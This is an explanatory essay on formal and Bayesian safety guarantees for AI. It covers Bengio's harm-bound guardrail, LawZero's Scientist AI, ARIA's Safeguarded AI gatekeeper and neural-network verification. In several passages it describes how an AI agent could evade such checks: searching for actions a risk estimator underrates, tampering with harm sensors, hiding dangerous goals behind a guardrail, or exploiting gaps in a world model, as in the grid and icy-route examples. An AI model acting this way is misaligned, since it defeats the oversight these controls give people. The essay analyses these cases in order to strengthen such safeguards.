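A measured failure rate depends on one description of the world being right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers many descriptions at once. Each description, or *theory*, is a full probabilistic account of how observations arise, and it also gives the probability that any proposed action will cause harm. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability. As data come in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the others, which gives each theory a *posterior* probability. The average of the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by their posteriors, is a natural estimate of an action's risk, but it can be low even when the correct theory gives a high probability of harm, if that theory's posterior is small.

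The proposed guardrail discards theories that have become too implausible, takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts, and blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold. To decide what to keep, it ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example with four theories:

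| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 90% |

The average risk is about 1.6 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 5 per cent would allow the action. With α = 0.01, the cautious rule keeps the first three theories and the highest prediction is 60 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the action. Raising α slightly, to 0.02, makes the rule drop the third theory as well, which lowers the highest prediction to 2 per cent and reverses the decision.

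The theorem says how small α has to be. Choose an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every possible action, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest prediction among the theories kept.

The proof uses the fact that, if the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior never rises in expectation. The posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. As long as it stays above that level, it exceeds α. Because all posteriors sum to 1, the rule then keeps the true theory, and the highest prediction among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true theory's.

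The bound is much stronger than a measured error rate because it holds for every possible action. An optimiser can search through all the available actions, and the bound still holds for whichever one it picks. The data also don't have to be independent samples. The paper has another version for independent samples, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, but it holds only after some unspecified number of observations.

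The assumptions are demanding:

- The true theory must be on the list, which must be countable, and must have a prior above zero.
- The designer needs some lower limit on that prior to choose α, although nobody knows which theory is true.
- The theories must treat harm as a yes-or-no event, and the true theory must identify it correctly.
- The guardrail must compute the posteriors exactly.

The third assumption causes a problem if harm enters the data through a sensor. One theory might be that harm occurred, and another that the sensor only recorded harm. Both predict the same data until the sensor fails or someone tampers with it, after which the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until then if α is small enough. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the system could avoid even the first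 instance of tampering.

The experiments use a gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has a public string of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden string determines the rewards. A lever pays on average one unit for each position where both strings have a one, but the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. The agent has up to 25 pulls and prefers levers it expects to pay well, so its objective conflicts with safety. Each guardrail setting ran for 10,000 episodes.

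With α near 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At high α, it also tended to underestimate the risk of levers whose true chance of exploding was 50 per cent. There are 1,024 possible hidden strings, all equally likely at first, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001 the theorem gives no guarantee, so even in this tiny world the guarantee applies only when the guardrail is extremely cautious.

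The threshold also applies to one action at a time. If the guardrail allows a 10 per cent risk of explosion on each pull and the agent always takes that much risk, the machine has a 93 per cent chance of exploding within 25 pulls, even if the risks are known exactly.

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes these as toy settings where exact calculation is possible. For larger settings, it proposes training neural networks to approximate the posteriors and find the cautious theory. The paper lists the resulting errors as an open problem, including the danger that the agent learns to exploit weaknesses in the risk estimate. The bound holds for every action only if the calculation is exact, and a capable agent could search for the actions that an approximation gets wrong, even if they are only one in a million.

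### What the Scientist AI programme has built

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposed a system called Scientist AI. Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero that June to develop it. The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The designers want it to be highly capable without having goals.

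The first step is to rewrite the training data so that they separate facts from claims. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, even though he was wrong. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues expect that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would start repeating them, whereas the Predictor would learn more about the people who make them. Under the second principle, *consequence invariance*, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly. A system rewarded when its predictions come true could also learn to make them come true.

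One planned way to prevent this is to ask, during training, how likely an event would be if the Predictor gave each of many different answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate replies to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the effects of the Predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55 per cent. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and compares that with the chance of harm if it gave no answer. The difference is too large, so the system returns "noprediction". This guardrail averages over explanations using the posterior, whereas the 2024 bound used the most pessimistic plausible theory. It should therefore block fewer harmless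 requests, but it could also give too little weight to a correct theory that has a low posterior probability.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that stays dangerous behind its guardrail, given assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are. A dangerous Predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training contains no signal that favours such coordination. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required 40 particular errors, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of occurring, all 40 would occur together about once in a trillion times. But a single misconception could produce all of them, just as a shared weakness can fool two checkers, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that such coordinated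 errors are rare.

The theorem addresses hidden goals inside the Predictor, not misuse or harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power. Those errors may be uncoordinated when the Predictor makes them, but an agent working under the guardrail can coordinate them by searching for actions whose risk the Predictor underestimates. The argument defines safety relative to what the data support, so if the data contain no sign of some danger, even a perfect Predictor will miss it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI a supporting role in a larger architecture that also includes independent verification and human approval.

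So far the programme has produced more theory than software. The 2026 paper states what rewriting the training data has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. An empirical study on LawZero's *Research* page tests ordinary language models, not the Predictor, on whether they can detect disturbances to their internal activations. LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

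Even if it works, it isn't obvious how people should use it. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all, since the trusted system could do the work at a similar cost. Fornasiere and colleagues, who want an untrusted generator to make proposals for a trusted system to check, could reply that checking a proposal is often easier than coming up with it. The objection is still a good one when judging a plan takes as much knowledge as making it. Bengio also now thinks that the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026. If so, the objection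 mostly goes away, but the agent's search for good actions could then find ones that the Predictor wrongly rates as good.

Well-founded AI in Russell's sense would go further than Scientist AI, where the posterior that training aims at is exact but a large network still gives the answers. LawZero wants the network to reason through explicit causal statements that people can inspect, which would recover some of the decomposition into components.

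### Can such systems compete?

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, predicted that "in the coming decade" AI would swing back from pure deep learning towards modular systems based on logic and probability. Neural networks would mainly connect these systems to raw data such as images. He expected this partly because deep learning often generalised badly and needed too much data, and because engineers can improve a knowledge-based system by simply telling it things. He acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example of the modular approach.

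Four years later, the most capable general systems are still large neural networks, and developers have made them much larger. The prediction could still come true by 2032, but part of the case for it has weakened. In 2022 Russell called the language understanding of such systems brittle and often parrot-like, but Claude now writes machine-checked proofs about real software, as the first section described. The safety argument has held up better than the performance argument, because engineers still can't inspect a network's parts the way they can inspect NET-VISA's.

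Exact methods can work on a huge scale when the task suits them. In May 2020, Google's Knowledge Graph held 500 billion facts about five billion entities, and Google used it to answer more than a third of searches directly. NET-VISA outperformed software based on a century of seismology, and its first version took a few minutes to write. But seismologists already knew which quantities mattered and how they were related. Nobody has a comparable model of everything people ask a general-purpose AI to do. Schmidt Sciences' page *Stuart Russell* describes Russell's project as an "alternative bet" to deep learning. The page lists five resulting papers, including one on inference for probabilistic programs and one on how a chess-playing neural network looks ahead, but none presents a general-purpose agent built from logical and probabilistic components.

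Russell expected AI systems to have an exact core with neural networks at the edges, but many current systems have a language model at the core and exact components around it. In *LexGuard*, from *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), one language model argues as prosecutor and another as defence counsel. Both extract facts from a case, link them to passages in the text and suggest laws that might apply. A logic solver then determines which laws apply to those facts. The solver meets an exact specification, but its conclusion can still be wrong if the language models extracted the facts incorrectly.

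There is good evidence that adding exact components need not make an AI system less useful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) compared AI agents with and without rules enforced by ordinary code. Agents without this code broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of runs. The code made those violations impossible, and the agents' usefulness rose slightly or stayed about the same. The comparison provides no evidence about harms that nobody has written a rule against.

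Language models could also write probabilistic programs. Russell's article named two bottlenecks in probabilistic programming: slow inference and the difficulty of learning a model's structure, meaning which quantities exist and how they depend on each other. A language model can propose a structure from a plain description of the problem, and an inference algorithm can then test it against data. People could read the resulting program and question its assumptions, which they can't do with the language model's weights.

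That would ease the second bottleneck but not the first. It would also raise the same problem as specifications written by language models, because a program with a false assumption is as precise as a correct one. Data can expose errors about common events but contain little about rare disasters or adversaries who have not yet acted. If the language model that wrote the program also chooses the actions, it may have better information than any reviewer about which of the program's assumptions are false.

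## Checking plans against a model of the world

A proof about an AI's code doesn't establish how the AI will affect the world outside the computer. Bug-free software that controls a power grid can still cause a blackout. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals that extend formal verification to effects in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) builds the guarantee from three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model.

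The AI itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this approach with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Unlike a bridge, though, an optimiser may search for conditions its engineers overlooked.

### The guarantee as a formula

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks the AI's next action from what it has observed so far. Suppose people agree on a set M of world models that they accept as possible descriptions of reality. A typical certificate then proves that

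for every model m in M, P(violation under policy π in model m) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the risk that people will tolerate, such as one in a million per hour. In the paper's more general formal definition, the specification assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier calculates or estimates. The formula above covers the case where this number is the probability of a violation.

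The previous section's bound on harm also relied on the most pessimistic of several theories, but Bayes' rule decided which theories to keep. Here people can choose the models, and the guarantee assumes that reality behaves like at least one model in M, the set they accepted. If it does, the bound holds for any policy that passes the check, however many policies the AI searched through to find it. If every model in M leaves out the same route to harm, policies that use this route can also pass, and an AI that gains from them is likely to find one. The contents of M therefore matter more as AI becomes more capable.

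Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The numbers in different columns are not comparable.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
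| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few tractable properties | Random tests from a template |
| 4 | Proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failing inputs |
| 5 | None; the property holds in every possible world | Written by AI in parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
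| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in any context | As 6, but looking first where failures are likely |
| 8 | | | As 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0 nobody has stated the assumptions about the world, while level 5 needs no assumptions because the property doesn't depend on the outside world. For example, a correct sorting program returns a sorted list whatever is happening elsewhere. A guarantee that nobody gets hurt will usually need a world model somewhere between these levels. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it, but the overall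 guarantee then depends on the looser model too.

The paper calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 7, the risk estimate is guaranteed to become correct only as computing time approaches infinity, so it could be far too low when somebody has to decide whether to run a plan.

### Following one plan through the gatekeeper

Dalrymple also designed a research programme around these ideas for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a *gatekeeper*, a safeguard that lets an AI act only within agreed limits. Powerful AI would do much of the work of building it, by helping experts write the world model and specification, searching for proofs, and training controllers that are easy to verify. People would audit the models and a formally verified proof checker would check the proofs, so in principle nobody would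 have to trust the AI that produced them.

Here is an invented example. A town gets power through a line that can carry 60 megawatts. Over the next hour, the town will need between 60 and 80 megawatts, and a local wind farm will supply between 10 and 30. A battery holds 20 megawatt-hours. The specification is that the line never carries more than 60 megawatts, where

load on the line = demand − wind − battery output.

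The AI first proposes to charge the battery at 5 megawatts because electricity is cheap. In the worst case the load would be 80 − 10 + 5 = 75 megawatts, so no valid proof exists. The gatekeeper rejects the plan and returns the worst case as a counterexample.

The AI then proposes to discharge the battery at 12 megawatts. It attaches a proof that the load peaks at 80 − 10 − 12 = 58 megawatts, when demand is highest and wind is lowest. The gatekeeper checks the proof and allows the plan. The check doesn't depend on why the AI chose 12 megawatts or how many other plans it considered.

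This certificate covers one hour. Two hours at 12 megawatts would take 24 megawatt-hours, more than the battery holds. The AI must get a new plan approved before the hour is over, or the system moves to a safe mode.

Meanwhile, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model. If a storm shuts down the wind farm, its supply falls to zero, outside the assumed range of 10 to 30 megawatts. The certificate then no longer applies, and the load could reach 68 megawatts. The monitor hands control to a *backup controller*, a simpler system that performs worse but is safe in more situations. The backup disconnects a factory that always uses 15 megawatts, which halts production there but brings the load down to at most 53. It has its own certificate, which assumes only that the wind farm supplies zero megawatts or more. The line is safe if the switch works and the backup acts before the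 line overheats.

The trusted base here includes the demand forecast, the sensors, the battery's true charge and the line's rating. It also includes the assumption that the AI can affect the grid only through the battery. If the AI could also message households about cheap electricity at six o'clock, it could push demand above 80 megawatts while following its approved plan exactly.

### Stopping a car with imperfect knowledge

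The wind range in that example is a poor forecast, but it is good enough for the proof because it is an *over-approximation*, a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. A policy that is safe for everything the model allows is therefore safe for whatever the real system does.

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. Nobody knows exactly how well it will brake, but the world model says it slows by between 4 and 8 metres per second every second. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is v²/2a. This gives

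400 / (2 × 8) = 25 metres with the best braking, and

400 / (2 × 4) = 50 metres with the worst.

The car always stops within 50 metres, so the verifier can certify a policy of braking 60 metres before an obstacle. The proof holds even if the deceleration varies, as long as it never falls below 4 m/s². The spare 10 metres would also cover a half-second delay before the brakes work.

A more precise model could be less safe. If the engineers used only the average deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, they would calculate a stopping distance of about 33 metres and might approve braking 40 metres from the obstacle. On a day when the car decelerated at only 4, it would hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

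If the road is icy and the car can slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 400 / (2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop. It starts braking at 60 metres as planned and hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second, or 46 kilometres per hour. The proof contains no mistake, but the certificate doesn't apply because the model doesn't cover these conditions.

The engineers can widen the range of possible decelerations to between 2 and 8 metres per second squared. The car must then start braking 100 metres away, or drive at no more than about 15.5 metres per second if it can see only 60 metres ahead. If the deceleration could be as low as 0.5, the car would need 400 metres to stop from its original speed. If the model allows the brakes to fail completely, no distance is enough and the verifier can't approve any driving. A useful model therefore has to leave out some possibilities, and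 the engineers need evidence that those possibilities are rare.

If one trip in a thousand meets ice that the model leaves out, the total risk is at most ε + 0.001. But this bound holds only if the AI doesn't influence which trips are icy. If it also chooses the route and is rewarded for arriving early, it might prefer an icy mountain road to a longer dry one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calculates that if the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ over *n* steps. That is about 99 per cent for 10 steps, 90 per cent for 100 and 37 per cent for 1,000. Short plans are therefore much easier to guarantee, provided that the 0.001 limit still holds under the policy the AI chose.

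A backup controller makes short plans more useful. In the *black-box simplex architecture*, the system checks only that the backup could still take over safely after the next step, without proving that the main controller is safe in the long run. Suppose the backup works by braking, and the system checks every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2 metres. At 53 metres from the obstacle, the car can drive on because the backup could still stop it in time from 51 metres. At 51 metres, the backup brakes immediately because waiting until the next check, at 49 metres, would be too late.

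On ice, this design fails along with the original policy, because the backup's proof also assumes a deceleration of at least 4. A monitor that detects the ice only when the car brakes is too late, since the car needs 100 metres to stop and has 51. The monitor has to detect the ice while the car is still at least 100 metres away, perhaps from the temperature or wheel slip.

### Can anyone model biology or society?

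Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for AI safety, doubts that this approach extends to the dangers people worry about most. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, has organised replies to him and to Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the framework was drafted but doesn't accept its main claims.

Dickson argues, first, that a proof needs a complete set of symbolic rules, which we don't have for the natural sciences, let alone for society. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies that we do know the fundamental laws, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models of bridges, fluids and circuits. He may well be right about the fundamental laws, but in practice scientists find out how most materials behave by measuring them. Someone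 who knew only quantum field theory would have little idea how water freezes under pressure. A level 4 world model would need proofs that connect the fundamental laws to such everyday behaviour, and for living things these proofs don't exist.

Ammann argues in reply that the model needs to be sound but not exact, and her argument doesn't depend on having complete rules. Her example is proving that a virus can't infect people. One could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling each pair within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This doesn't require predicting how ill a particular patient will get, which is hopeless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, as over-approximations often do. Ammann accepts that using such a test as part of a wider defence is beyond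 current capabilities.

Hatfield-Dodds considers it laughable to claim that anyone can build models of such systems that are both sound and informative. The virus test shows why this is difficult. It is sound only if its model never misses a pair of proteins that would let the virus in, and a more cautious model rejects more harmless sequences. The test also covers only one kind of harm, so a virus that destroyed the world's rice harvest could pass. Still, his dismissal is too broad, because engineers already use cautious models of braking and power lines. The disagreement is about how far the method can extend beyond systems like these.

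Omohundro suggests leaving biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may make, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. This theorem is much easier to prove, but it covers only the machine. The board's judgement that the listed sequences are harmless would remain unproven.

Dickson's second objection is that even with perfect rules, predicting what a virus does to a person from first principles would require measuring a whole body in impossible detail. Ammann replies that a range is often enough, as it was for the car. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its soft rubber was difficult to model, but with three springs added to the simulation, the robot learned to beat most human players. This approximation has no certified error limit, so a monitor would have to detect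 when it failed.

Ranges work less well when small differences grow quickly. If an error doubles every hour, an error of 1 unit grows to nearly 17 million units in a day. Ammann proposes verifying short plans and measuring again before each new one. This works for a power grid, where an overload shows up within minutes, but not for a disease that spreads unnoticed for weeks, because every hour of the plan could pass a check that looks only one hour ahead. The simplex design has the same problem, because checking that a backup could still rescue the situation requires predicting the whole rescue. That rescue takes five seconds for a car but could take years for a disease or a damaged institution.

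Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to be possible. This is a good argument that such models could exist, but weaker evidence that the people checking the plans will have them. An AI also only has to predict what its plan depends on, whereas the verifier needs a model that covers every way the plan could do unacceptable harm.

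The third objection is that outsiders can't tell from a proof about a physical machine whether the machine matches its description, or whether someone has altered it since. By contrast, anyone who has a program and its proof can run a checker on both. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, supported by secure hardware. For example, a sensor could erase its secret key if anyone tampered with it, so that it could no longer sign its reports.

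Suppose a regulator receives signed reports from such sensors in a data centre. The signatures are good evidence that the right devices sent the reports. But the company could still have connected a sensor to the wrong cable or have an unreported second data centre, so somebody still has to visit. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, lists this problem among its open challenges, saying that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

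Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates have well-understood, closed domains in mind when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but point to current and near-future AI in general, which is far less limited, when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann largely accepts the limits, saying the approach suits areas with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. Dalrymple set similar criteria for the programme's first applications, which had to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle".

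Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. They might, but separate guarantees can interfere with each other. In an example from Dalrymple's thesis, a lockdown during an epidemic changes electricity demand, so a controller that is safe in its model of the epidemic could push demand outside the range that the grid controller's proof assumes. The programme therefore sought a common modelling language for joining such models, but someone must still notice the connection and include it.

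Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but sees no point in it for anyone who believes there is a guarantee. Monitoring and a guarantee are compatible, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring checks for signs that it is wrong. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests a promise about the world, while the proof establishes only a conditional statement about a model.

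### Defining harm to people

Even a perfect world model doesn't determine what to forbid. A rule such as "the AI never harms anyone" is harder to specify than "the line never carries more than 60 megawatts." Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway.

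Defining harm by comparison with doing nothing protects people less the more they depend on the AI. Suppose an AI has run a town's grid for years, and the whole town would lose power if it stopped. In an emergency, it disconnects a hospital when it could have disconnected a factory. The hospital would also have lost power if the AI had done nothing, so by this definition the patients have not been harmed. Another baseline, such as what a competent human operator would have done, would help here but would need its own definition.

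The verifier also needs a definition of "harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the world model would have to include much of human life. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A third option is to train a neural network to learn the concept of harm from examples, which is level 4 in the table. The proof would then apply only to harm as the network classifies it, and an optimiser could search for harmful outcomes that the network classifies as harmless.

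A further problem with learning people's preferences from their behaviour is that most sources of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different sets of preferences. The paper acknowledges that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimisation, for the same reasons that measures fail when they become targets.

A proposed partial solution is to require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. If an AI must keep a power line's load below 60 megawatts in every accepted case, it gains nothing by reducing the load further, whereas a score without an upper limit would reward ever more extreme behaviour. This removes the incentive to go beyond what the specification requires, but the AI will usually have a second objective, such as saving money, and can pursue it at the expense of anything the specification leaves out.

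Harm can be hard to define even in software. Proving that a program does what its owner wants is difficult but feasible. But suppose the program can also send requests to other people's servers, and one of those servers has an unknown bug that a certain series of harmless-looking requests would trigger. Proving that the program never triggers such a bug would require a specification that covers the hidden flaws of every server the program can reach. Forbidding all outside contact would be easy to specify but would make the program useless for many purposes.

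Ammann prefers not to rely on a general definition of harm. Experts in each area would define a set of states to avoid, such as an overloaded power line, and state separately what the AI should achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues add that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car doesn't hit anyone" can be defined using the positions of the car and the people around it, even though correct pedestrian detection can't be. A proof that the car meets this definition would still need an assumption about how often it fails to detect people.

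They also argue that almost every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that theirs at least lets people inspect it. This is an advantage because a regulator can, for example, read a list of forbidden states and ask why it doesn't mention hospitals. But an incomplete list does more damage when people believe it comes with a guarantee, because they may then relax other precautions.

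### What ARIA's programme did

The Safeguarded AI programme was a chance to test these ideas in practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, its budget is £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that a system with a gatekeeper could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications.

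Dalrymple hoped the demonstration would change what governments and companies believed was possible. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if the necessary research took less than about 15 years and the guaranteed systems offered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. He estimated that they currently believed the figures were 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped a successful programme would move those beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent.

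Most of the visible work has been on theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the funded teams lists 22 theory projects on topics such as probabilistic programs, the mathematics of combining models, and certificates for systems with random behaviour. For applications, ARIA first funded small projects to study what users needed and to draft models. It describes one in detail, SAILS, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is working with industrial partners on AI tools, but ARIA's description doesn't mention a running controller or a safety certificate. That is normal for a first phase, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the guarantees would work.

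For machine learning, ARIA planned to give one organisation a grant of £18 million. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* set a deadline of 1 October 2025, but the agency then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA decided to expand the tools instead, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

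ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. It had also hoped that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but by then they had. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

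In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call open until July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components such as seL4 could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. But proofs for large systems took too much labour, which ARIA expects AI to change. AI-written proofs about existing software suggest that this expectation is reasonable.

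ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested gatekeepers in a physical system, so these changes are not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. Neither of ARIA's main reasons was that proofs or world models had turned out to be impossible. The faster progress that made the machine-learning grant unnecessary might even make gatekeepers cheaper to build.

The changes do count against the plan for getting people to use gatekeepers. A gatekeeper can only restrain an AI placed behind it. If other people can run equally dangerous systems without one, even a perfect proof about the restrained system doesn't protect anyone from the others. That risk is a good reason to strengthen the software these systems might attack, whether or not gatekeepers work.

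Dickson's objections are also weakest for software, because programs follow exact rules and an outsider can check a proof against the same code. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda. That seems too narrow, because secure software makes it harder for an AI to break into systems and for thieves to steal a dangerous model. But verifying a firewall would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a sound model of an epidemic.

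Ammann still wants to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She also concedes in her thesis that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, although the original design was meant to reduce the need to trust AI. There is no decision yet on whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

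## Proving limits on a neural network's outputs

The gatekeeper treats the AI as a black box and checks only its plans. Other researchers try to prove properties of the trained network itself. This is easier in one respect, because a network is already an exact mathematical object made of numbers and simple operations, so researchers don't have to model it. The hard part is proving what the network does on every input in a set that is far too large to test one by one.

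### Bounding a network with two neurons

Many networks alternate weighted sums with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A very small example is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. *Interval propagation* follows the whole range of inputs through the network one operation at a time. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This over-approximation is sound, but too wide to prove the specification. The true range is 0 to 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The computed range is wider because it includes the case where both terms are 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

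Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and the second is between 0 and 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the terms swap ranges. Both halves give an output range of 0 to 1, so the verifier has proved the specification.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. The leading tools bound each ReLU above and below with straight lines, written as functions of x. On this range, ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. In deep networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split.

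Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, verification tools use *branch and bound*, which splits a case further only if its bounds are too loose to determine whether the output stays within the limit.

Probably no method avoids exponential growth on every network, because networks can encode a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 or 1, and a solution makes every clause true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this example clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network with one such neuron per clause, and two more per variable to penalise values between 0 and 1, can represent the whole puzzle. Proving a limit on the network's output then amounts to proving that the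 puzzle has no solution. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that any method takes exponential time on some instances.

Hard cases exist, but engineers may not encounter them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 puzzles of this kind in the field's annual contest, some with as many as 100 variables.

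### What verifiers can prove in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) lists eight teams, and eleven entered the 2026 competition. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months by having Claude write the code, came second.

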